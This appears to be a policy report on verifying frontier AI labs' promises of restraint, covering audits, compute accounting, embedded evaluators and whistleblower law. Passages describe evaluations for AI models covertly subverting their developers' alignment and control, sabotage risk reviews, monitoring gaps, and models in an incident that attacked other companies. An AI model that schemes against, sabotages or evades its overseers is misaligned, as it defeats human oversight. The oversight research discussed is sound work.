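OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said there was an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and that it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of their review. But it acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore told readers that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight or accountability".

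A lab that can block publication of an audit could allow favourable reports and stop critical ones, so readers would see only clean results. Announcing each audit when it starts would at least let readers notice a missing report. A published report may also show a better result than the auditor first found. An earlier version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues with Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to sabotage human work. The final version listed 3 and 9, after Anthropic had fixed many of them. Those fixes are a benefit of the audit, but someone judging how carefully the lab works without an auditor would want both sets of numbers, which METR supplied.

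Even when an adverse finding is published, the company may not act on it. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. Of 179 findings that pointed to a significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate company response on the public record. Of a broader set of 211 adverse findings, only one led to binding action. Companies may have fixed some problems without saying so, but outsiders cannot rely on fixes they have no evidence of. An audit contract could specify the consequences in advance, for example by requiring the auditor to report any breach to the regulator and the lab to stop the training run until the breach is resolved.

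### The four assurance levels

To show readers how much an audit leaves on trust, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What remains on trust | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; questions to several versions of a system, raw reasoning, some documents and interviews | Most of the lab's statements; that practice matches the documents; that there are no hidden models or training runs | Achievable, with early pilots done |
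| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to model internals, samples of training logs, records of computing use, interviews across departments | That the samples are representative; that the lab is not actively deceiving the auditor; that there are no hidden training runs | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models and records, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | That the monitoring and hardware work as intended; that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
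| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams, surprise inspections, tamper-evident records | That nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They considered AAL-3 at least very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible, so the dates in the table depend on heavy investment.

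METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report is among the first audits placed at AAL-1. METR's assessment depended on a list of assumptions, which it asked Anthropic to confirm. Anthropic answered, but METR could not publish the answers, so the public had to trust both Anthropic's statements and METR's reading of them.

An audit at AAL-1 or AAL-2 cannot detect a training run that the lab does not disclose. An AAL-2 auditor could compare a dated plan with records of computing use to support the claim that a known run started six weeks late, but could not confirm that the lab was training nothing else in the meantime. Confirming that would require AAL-3, with reliable accounts of how the lab used its chips. Anthropic and OpenAI gave some evaluators closer access in autumn 2026, but this does not amount to AAL-3 unless it covers the whole company.

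The proposal comes largely from people who want auditing to grow. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, runs AVERI, an institute that promotes frontier AI audits. According to The Decoder, AVERI has raised $7.5 million, partly from an insurance business, the AI Underwriting Company, and from employees of AI labs. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute plans pilot audits but does not aim to become the main auditor. These interests are a reason to treat the proposal's readiness dates as optimistic, though it openly lists what each level cannot detect.

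### Showing that something did not happen

An auditor checking a lab's restraint has to show that the lab did not start a run, exceed a limit or use a model too early, whereas a product auditor looks for faults in something that exists. A log that shows no breach supports this only if a breach would have been recorded, so complete records matter more than how deeply the auditor tests any one model.

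Accountants have the same difficulty with hidden debts, because checking every debt in a company's books won't reveal one that nobody wrote down. They therefore start from sources outside the company, such as banks and suppliers, and look for matching entries in the books. They also reconcile totals that should agree, examine transactions near the end of the accounting year, and sometimes arrive unannounced to count the stock.

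For a lab, the total to reconcile is the time its chips were available:

unexplained chip-hours = (chips × hours) − chip-hours in logged jobs − recorded idle chip-hours

Suppose a lab has the equivalent of one million H100 chips, which provide 720 million chip-hours over 30 days. If the logs and idle records account for 97% of those hours, 21.6 million are unaccounted for. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a hidden training run could use about 3 × 10^25 operations in that time. That is three times the EU's notification threshold of 10^25, and after four such months the run would also pass SB 53's threshold of 10^26. To rule out a run of 10^25 operations within the month, the records would have to account for slightly more than 99% of the chip-hours.

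The auditor needs a count of the chips that does not come from the lab. Because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware, the auditor could use bills from cloud companies the way accountants use bank statements, as an outside check on the lab's own records. A lab could still rent from a supplier it never mentions, so the auditor should also look for unexplained payments in the lab's financial accounts. Brundage and colleagues call tracking computing power "compute accounting" and consider it technically challenging. At the lower assurance levels, they expect auditors to take claims about computing power largely on trust. Cryptographic proof of how chips were used might eventually reduce the need for trust.

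Reconciliation will not expose a forbidden run that the lab logs under a false name, such as "safety evaluation". To find one, an auditor could pick chip-hours at random and examine the code, data and staff behind each. Picking jobs at random would work badly, because a huge training run may be a single job among thousands. If the run used 5% of all chip-hours and the auditor would recognise it from any one of them, the chance of missing it after n independent picks would be 0.95^n, which is 29% after 24 picks and just under 5% after 59. If the run used only 0.5%, the chance of missing it after 59 picks would be 74%.

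Surprise checks make it harder to prepare a false record. On a day the lab does not know in advance, an auditor could list everything running on its chips and later compare the list with the logs. The auditor could also test whether the logs are complete by having an engineer start a harmless job without telling the people who keep them. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical scheme, in which a supervisor randomly changes something and sees whether the person being supervised reports it. If the harmless job is missing from the logs, the absence of a forbidden run from them is only weak evidence that none took place.

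Just as an accountant checks year-end transactions, an auditor of Anthropic's 14-day wait would also compare the lab's stated end of training with the dates of the last checkpoints and the model's first uses in research. A lab that backdated the end of training by ten days would wait only four days.

If a lab refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditing standards already provide. Gaps in the records deserve similar treatment. An auditor might report finding no breach in records covering 97% of chip-hours, and list the records the lab refused to provide, rather than report that "the lab kept its promise". Readers could then estimate how large a breach the audit might have missed.

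## Evaluators working inside the labs

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab with access close to an employee's, can avoid some of the limits of an audit done just before release. They may be able to watch a training run, read its records and question the engineers, so they could in principle confirm that a run planned for November did not begin until January.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and testing the model alone won't reveal those.

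### The September pledges

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" at once, and Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI the same day.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which both companies signed, is weaker. In it, companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). This seems to be the agreement under which six companies are to hire an auditor by the end of December. A lab could arguably keep that pledge by paying a firm to test a single model, without showing anyone its training records.

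Amodei's pledge does not specify how many evaluators a lab must admit, which records they may read, or what happens if the lab sends them away. The rules are clearer in banking, the precedent he cites. A bank examiner works for a public authority that can order the bank to change its conduct, and the bank cannot choose its examiner, end the examination or edit the findings. An evaluator at an AI lab has only the rights that the lab grants. The public may still learn more from embedded evaluators, because they plan to publish, while bank examiners mostly report to their regulator in confidence.

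Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a lab's decisions. The agreements signed since September differ mostly in the access they give evaluators. None of the published terms obliges a lab to act on what its evaluators find.

### METR's terms at Anthropic

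METR had worked with the labs on other terms before the pledges. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came out of a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR considered this a meaningful improvement on some earlier arrangements.

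Companies in the pilot could redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Companies could also withdraw without public notice at any time before approving the use of their non-public information. The report names four participants, but readers would not know if a fifth had joined and withdrawn.

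METR openly said it had accepted these terms because its work depends on good relations with the companies. This dependence affected both the offer of a silent exit and how hard METR resisted redactions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, although a reader deciding which lab to trust would want them.

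Anthropic announced new terms for reviews on 15 October, when it began giving six METR staff employee-like access. It supplied them with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that their access to internal tools and systems is almost the same as that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues published a review of Anthropic's risk report on 20 October, but they had started work under older terms, and Anthropic could veto that review. They expected future reviews to have different terms.

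Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". It wants evaluators to see this material and give the public evidence and reasoned conclusions. However, an outsider also needs to know about computing power and training schedules to check a promise to slow down. The public would probably have to rely on the evaluator's conclusion about such a promise, because Anthropic would want to redact the figures behind it.

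### OpenAI's agreements

In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI says in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that each group works within an agreed scope. The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

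| Evaluator | Main question | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How risky are Anthropic's models and practices? | Nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk team | Anthropic can redact but not veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, with a restriction on what staff say |
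| METR at OpenAI | Did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Checkpoints, samples of model activity and monitoring records from that run | General OpenAI terms |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training? | Model internals | Some findings, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

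The four assignments at OpenAI mostly concern the behaviour of models and the company's ability to detect problems. None is to check whether the company has slowed down. An evaluator who reads the records of a training run might notice that OpenAI had broken a promise to pause, but only if the run was within the agreed scope.

Apollo's assignment is the closest to a test of definite claims. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. They are looking for subversion, which means that a model tries to undermine the methods its developers use to align or control it or its successors. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence if it is to continue safely:

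1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
4. Monitoring would detect reasoning that leads to subversion.

The third claim depends on the fourth, because a clean record of internal use proves little if the monitoring would have missed an attempt. The third claim also covers everything the model did inside the company, so an evaluator who sees only some of that activity could refute it but not confirm it.

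Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a paused run had restarted a week early, for example, Apollo would need OpenAI's attestation or independent evidence, such as a log, before it could tell the public. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, and an attestation would at least put the company on record if the statement later turned out to be false. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo may also explain how redactions affect its findings, and OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

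Transluce has only six weeks to assess OpenAI from the inside, starting in early December. It states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which seriously limits anyone checking a promise about internal use. However, the full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone above OpenAI's management will read them.

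Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily and with credible groups, but he considers them a retreat from Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz thinks they plausibly do meet the Accord, and hopes the pilot will lead to the access Altman promised. He thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work, since its primary audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

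EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo considered its access too narrow for a credible embedded evaluation. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If so, Apollo can hardly test the claim about internal use. OpenAI says the pilot provides models, training records, monitoring information, staff support and computing resources, and calls it a first phase. Transluce and OpenAI have agreed that a broader assessment should follow in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

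Even limited access can produce unwelcome findings. METR's *Updates* lists 2026 exercises in which outsiders tested how Anthropic and OpenAI monitor their internal AI agents and found gaps at both companies.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

The most informative result so far is METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, published on 5 November with its review of the company's August risk report. METR began work on 12 August, a month before Amodei's pledge, and finished on 29 October. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over those eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed Anthropic employees in about 15 sessions and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power for training, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic also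 shared staff surveys, its own analyses of how much AI speeds up employees' work, and forecasts for a future model.

Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR relied on data that Anthropic supplied, so readers still have to trust that the data were complete.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear right answer or measure of success, so the result may not extend to messier work. METR said its uncertainty was high and that it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3 instead of 2.

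The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the slope of the scores since October 2025 with the slope before:

acceleration = (points gained per year since October 2025) / (points gained per year before)

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In one year, Anthropic made roughly as much progress as would have taken two years at the old pace. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results between 1.1 and 2.9.

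The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. These explanations imply different things about how much Anthropic has really sped up, and the benchmark scores alone are not enough to determine which is right.

Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old rate. Adding the newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9 and made the jump harder to dismiss in this way. An outsider could not have made this correction, because Anthropic had not released the models.

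### Whether AI caused the speedup

METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but considers that figure substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, though it is confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain the speedup. It found no clear bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

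*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024 by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, offers a rival explanation. It points out that the public Epoch index had already begun rising faster in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. That acceleration belonged mainly to OpenAI, and Anthropic's public models showed a similar doubling only in late 2025. Each lab therefore seems to have sped up once, by a factor of about two. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI agents, which were not good enough in 2024 to help much with research. Anthropic's may have come from the same change in training, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, about a year later.

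METR's view that other factors influenced the acceleration in late 2025 is partly consistent with this. But the two explanations lead to different predictions. If a new training method caused most of the speedup, Anthropic might continue at roughly its present rate, whereas if AI assistance caused it, better models should speed up research further, leading to still better models.

They also have different implications for how a lab could slow down. Suppose the old rate is 1, the new rate is 1.9, and the causes are additive. If AI assistance accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, removing it would lower the rate to about 1.2. If it accounts for only 20%, the rate would still be about 1.7. Limiting the use of AI in research would therefore restrain the lab much more in the first case than in the second.

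### What faster progress means for a call to slow down

Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, contrast METR's finding with Amodei's essay, which appeared during the assessment. The contrast looks bad for Anthropic, but it doesn't show that the company broke a promise, because in September it had committed only to admitting evaluators, not to any rate of progress. Amodei could also reply that the acceleration was his reason for wanting a slowdown.

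METR's estimate is also nearly useless for judging what Anthropic did after the essay. It covers about 13 months, and fewer than seven weeks of that came after 12 September. If the rate had been 1.9 until then and halved that day, the average over the whole period would still have been about 1.8. Even a complete standstill would have lowered it only to about 1.7, well inside METR's confidence interval.

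The estimate is more useful as a baseline. A company whose rate has risen from 1 to 1.9 could cut it by 25% and still improve its models 1.4 times as fast as before. To return to the old pace, it would have to cut its rate by 47% (33% to 64% across METR's interval). A lab that promises to slow down should therefore state which year's pace it is using as the baseline. If METR repeated the measurement with the same index and the same kinds of internal data, the public could learn whether the rate had fallen, though perhaps not why.

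The finding is stronger evidence because METR's team, according to Mowshowitz, had not expected substantial acceleration. It is less clear whether the finding was unwelcome to Anthropic. Rapid progress is embarrassing for a company that calls for a slowdown, but it appeals to investors, and Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time. Its willingness to let METR publish this result is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle one that hurt its business.

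### The redacted evidence

Anthropic left METR's main conclusions alone but redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It did so at the top of the report and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

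Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This reason concerns safety as well as commerce, because competitors could copy any published method that made research faster, and the race would speed up. But only METR and Anthropic know what was removed, so readers cannot check whether the reason applies to all of it.

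The public version relies heavily on the capability index, and readers cannot tell how strongly the hidden evidence supports it. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the private case is stronger than the one it could publish. But METR warns that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to put it together. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, among other material, so an outsider who wants to weigh METR's explanation of the speedup against nostalgebraist's lacks some of the evidence most likely to help.

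The British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which is examining the acceleration of AI research, tried to obtain the full report. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic about the report on 27 November and asked about the basis for the redactions. Without the full report, the committee has to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to provide either the unredacted report or the missing information. White wrote that the information was highly commercially sensitive and repeated that it could accelerate other developers. White also said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and called the findings serious. White conceded that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work", calling this a trade-off the company continues to assess.

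The worry about competitors is a good reason not to publish the report, but a weaker reason to withhold it from a committee that might read it in private. White did not offer a private reading. Anthropic may have feared a leak or wanted to avoid setting a precedent for other parliaments. The refusal is still less suspicious because METR, an outside organization, had already examined the evidence and published conclusions that Anthropic could not control.

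A committee that only makes requests has little leverage over a company based in another country. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would turn the request into a legal demand. Bank examiners have similar authority, since they don't need the bank's consent.

### Whether the evaluators are independent

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published four days after Amodei's essay, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no, arguing that METR is not meaningfully independent, is understaffed, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. To Gyges, presenting METR as a check is suspicious enough to look like an attempt to evade oversight.

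The charge about independence rests on METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. Under such rules, METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic.

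METR's answer addresses financial ties more than personal ones. It does not accept payment for its risk assessments or evaluations. It is funded by donations and reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it does not need Anthropic's fees to survive. This removes one of the incentives that corrupted the audits in Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. But companies do give METR access to their models and free use of them, which it relies on for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Because METR's work is to study the most advanced models, it has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the few companies that own them, as it admitted in its report on the spring pilot.

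Friendly relations can also distort evaluators' judgement without any dishonesty. Regulators who spend years among the people they supervise may come to share their assumptions, a process that political scientists call capture. Embedded evaluators work in the lab's offices and depend on its staff for explanations, which makes Karpf's question in September, whether the industry should police itself at all, especially relevant. Rotating the evaluators or sending several competing groups would reduce this danger, though each newcomer would need time to learn how the lab works. The four groups at OpenAI offer limited protection because each examines a different question and none can easily correct another's mistakes.

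The objection about staffing is now somewhat weaker. Two and a half full-time staff produced an estimate of Anthropic's pace that outsiders could not have made, and six people now have closer access. They could probably check one well-defined promise, such as the 14-day wait, by comparing a few dates and logs. But six people are far too few to watch everything a frontier lab does. Guaranteeing that no team at the lab was running a forbidden experiment would require something closer to the highest assurance levels that auditors have proposed.

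Gyges's point about revocable authority is the hardest to answer. METR can tell the public about redactions, and a lab that expelled its evaluators would presumably attract attention, which gives Anthropic a reason to keep them. But that protection is weakest when a lab has broken an important promise, because the lab may prefer a few days of bad publicity to the discovery of the breach. The right to disclose redactions stops a censored report from looking like a complete one, but it does not help an evaluator who never receives the relevant record.

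METR's own claim is more modest than the one Gyges attacks. In an earlier statement about its role, METR said it had not meant to claim "to have audited anything" or to provide meaningful oversight or accountability. The strong language about verification comes mostly from Amodei. Embedded evaluators can provide useful evidence without being a check in the way a bank examiner is, as long as readers do not treat their presence alone as proof that a lab is keeping its promises.

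Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess alignment. Accenture also earns money by helping companies and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in the success of the products it evaluates. If part of Anthropic's $1 billion pays for Accenture's work, Accenture will also depend on Anthropic for income.

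Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. It lists independence among its criteria for a good evaluator and specifies that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. A large commercial contract can create a similar financial interest, so a favourable report from Accenture should count for less than the same report from an unpaid evaluator, unless Accenture publishes enough of its evidence for others to check.

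## Whistleblowers

Embedded evaluators cannot always publish what staff tell them, so an employee who wants the public to know that a lab broke a promise may have to become a whistleblower. A whistleblower reports wrongdoing or danger at their own organisation to people who could act on it.

Employees know things that a lab's documents leave out. An engineer may know that a job logged as safety work was capability research. Someone who helped draft a risk report knows which awkward result was cut before publication. A manager who attended the meeting where a lab delayed a training run knows whether anyone mentioned safety or only the price of chips. Evidence about motives is especially valuable because outsiders have little of it.

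### From noticing a breach to telling the press

Suppose a Californian lab promised to wait 14 days after training a new model before using it for capability research, and an engineer there suspects that colleagues didn't wait. To be sure, the engineer has to know when the lab counts training as finished, which projects are exempt, and what the colleagues were doing. Few people know all of this. Someone who reads the job logs, for example, may never have seen the list of exemptions a lawyer wrote. If the promise was vague, even someone with all the facts may not be sure that the lab broke it.

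The engineer would normally tell a manager first, but the manager may have approved the work or be under pressure to keep to a schedule. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes a warning that failed at this step. Months before the Hugging Face incident, two employees emailed top executives. According to the article's opening, reproduced in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees say the company added no security measures. The public learned of the emails only after the models had attacked other companies.

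California's SB 53 also requires large labs to offer an anonymous internal channel. The lab must give the employee who filed a report monthly updates on its investigation, and must share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except with anyone a report accuses. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law does not explicitly forbid a lab from trying to find out who filed a report. If only five people knew about a breach, the lab can narrow its search to them even if the channel is secure.

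If the internal channel fails, the engineer can go to California's attorney general. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless somebody has broken the law. The report would also be exempt from the state's public records act. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised, aggregated annual summary of employees' reports. An outsider might learn how many reports lab employees had made, but not which lab or which promise they concerned.

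A newspaper could make the breach public, but SB 53 does not explicitly protect disclosures to the press. A careful journalist would also want documents or a second source, which are hard to find when few people know about it. The lab could dismiss the engineer for sharing confidential information, and outsiders would have to guess whether that was the real reason.

NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang around the start of October. The three allege that the company used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers, and they worry that it may walk back a recent safety commitment. OpenAI denies this, saying that they mishandled sensitive information and that it has not abandoned the commitment. Both sides could be partly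 right, since an employee who discusses safety with outsiders may well share something sensitive.

### The chance that somebody speaks

Let n be the number of employees who know about a breach, and suppose each would speak out with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − p)^n, so:

chance that someone speaks = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each informed employee independently has a 1% chance of speaking out, the chance that at least one does is about 39% with 50 informed employees and about 5% with five. Each of the five would need a nearly 10% chance of speaking out to match the group of 50.

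A lab can weaken whistleblowing as a check by telling fewer people what it is doing. It may have a good reason to restrict access, since this also protects models from theft, but measures that hide a training run from spies also hide it from most of the staff. Automation could have a similar effect. If AI agents take over work that used to need 50 researchers, a handful of people might be enough to run a forbidden experiment.

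The same numbers show how much outsiders can infer when no whistleblower appears. If nobody would accuse a lab that had kept its promise, silence has a probability of 1 when the lab kept the promise and about 0.61 when it broke the promise and 50 people knew. The likelihood ratio is about 1.65, which raises a 50% belief in the lab's restraint to 62%. If only five people would have known about a breach, silence raises that belief to just 51%.

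Employees' decisions about whether to speak out are linked. Colleagues often hold shares in the same company, so a scandal would make all of them poorer. One dismissal for speaking out can frighten a whole department. Loyalty also discourages employees from speaking out, especially if they believe their lab is the most responsible one in the race. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who publicly resigned from Anthropic in September, attributed this belief to the company's staff.

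Suppose there is a 90% chance that the mood at a lab keeps everyone silent, and a 10% chance that each employee would speak with probability 10%. The average probability per person is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of 50 employees speaks is about 10%, compared with 39% if they decided independently. Extra witnesses cannot raise it above 10%. With five employees, the chance falls only from about 5% to 4%. Shared pressures therefore matter most in large groups, where the simple formula that assumes independence is most reassuring.

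Employees can also encourage one another to speak out. After Coxon wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where Coxon used to work, was acting responsibly, two senior Anthropic researchers publicly confirmed some of the claims. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Support like this makes a whistleblower more credible, but the first person to speak has to do so without it.

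### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws are mostly designed for employees who report illegal conduct. A harder case is an employee who knows that a lab broke a voluntary promise of restraint that it could lawfully abandon.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Protection for reporting the broken promise | Protection for going to the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and California's general labour law | In force | Yes, if the promise is in the lab's safety framework; otherwise only for some employees, and only if they see a catastrophic danger | None explicit |
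| EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | In force; protection for AI Act reports since August 2026 | Only if the conduct also appears to breach the AI Act | In limited circumstances |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | US Senate bill | Only if the lab also seems to have broken federal law or neglected a substantial and specific danger | None |

California's general labour law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the government or to a superior. SB 53 makes it a legal violation for a lab to break a promise in its published safety framework, but this does not cover promises made only in an essay.

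For dangers that involve no legal violation, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects only "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the lab's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Using a model in research ten days early would rarely pose such a danger. According to the Institute for Law & AI, nobody knows exactly who is covered. The definition might include everyone who works on information security, or only part of the safety team, and an engineer may have to speak before a court decides whether the law protects them.

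California's AI law protected more whistleblowers in draft. Later amendments removed contractors from the protections, according to a California State Assembly analysis, although labs often hire contractors to test models for safety. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports critics' complaints that late changes narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards.

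An employee who qualifies for protection has a fairly strong position in court. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A court can also issue a temporary order against the lab and award legal fees. But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, so the employee's own lawsuit is the greater risk to a lab.

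Anyone with a professional connection to a company that provides general-purpose AI models can anonymously report suspected breaches of the AI Act through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The Commission's AI Office should acknowledge a report within seven working days and normally give feedback on its follow-up within three months, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Since 2 August 2026, the Whistleblower Directive has also protected people who report such breaches from retaliation. AIWI, a group that advises AI insiders, says this protection covers people whose contracts fall under EU law. An engineer employed in San Francisco could send a report but probably couldn't rely on the Directive if fired for it.

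Breaking a voluntary promise violates the AI Act only if the lab also neglected a legal duty, such as managing the serious risks of its most powerful models. The EU Whistleblower Directive protects public disclosure more broadly than the American rules do. It can protect someone who goes public after the authorities have failed to act in time, or when the public is in imminent danger.

The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a Senate bill, would cover current and former employees and contractors who report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or their superiors. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double the lost pay, and no contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into arbitration. Unlike SB 53, the bill does not require 50 potential victims, so it would protect warnings about many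 more dangers. But an employee who knew only that a lab had cut short a voluntary wait, with no obvious danger, would still have no protection.

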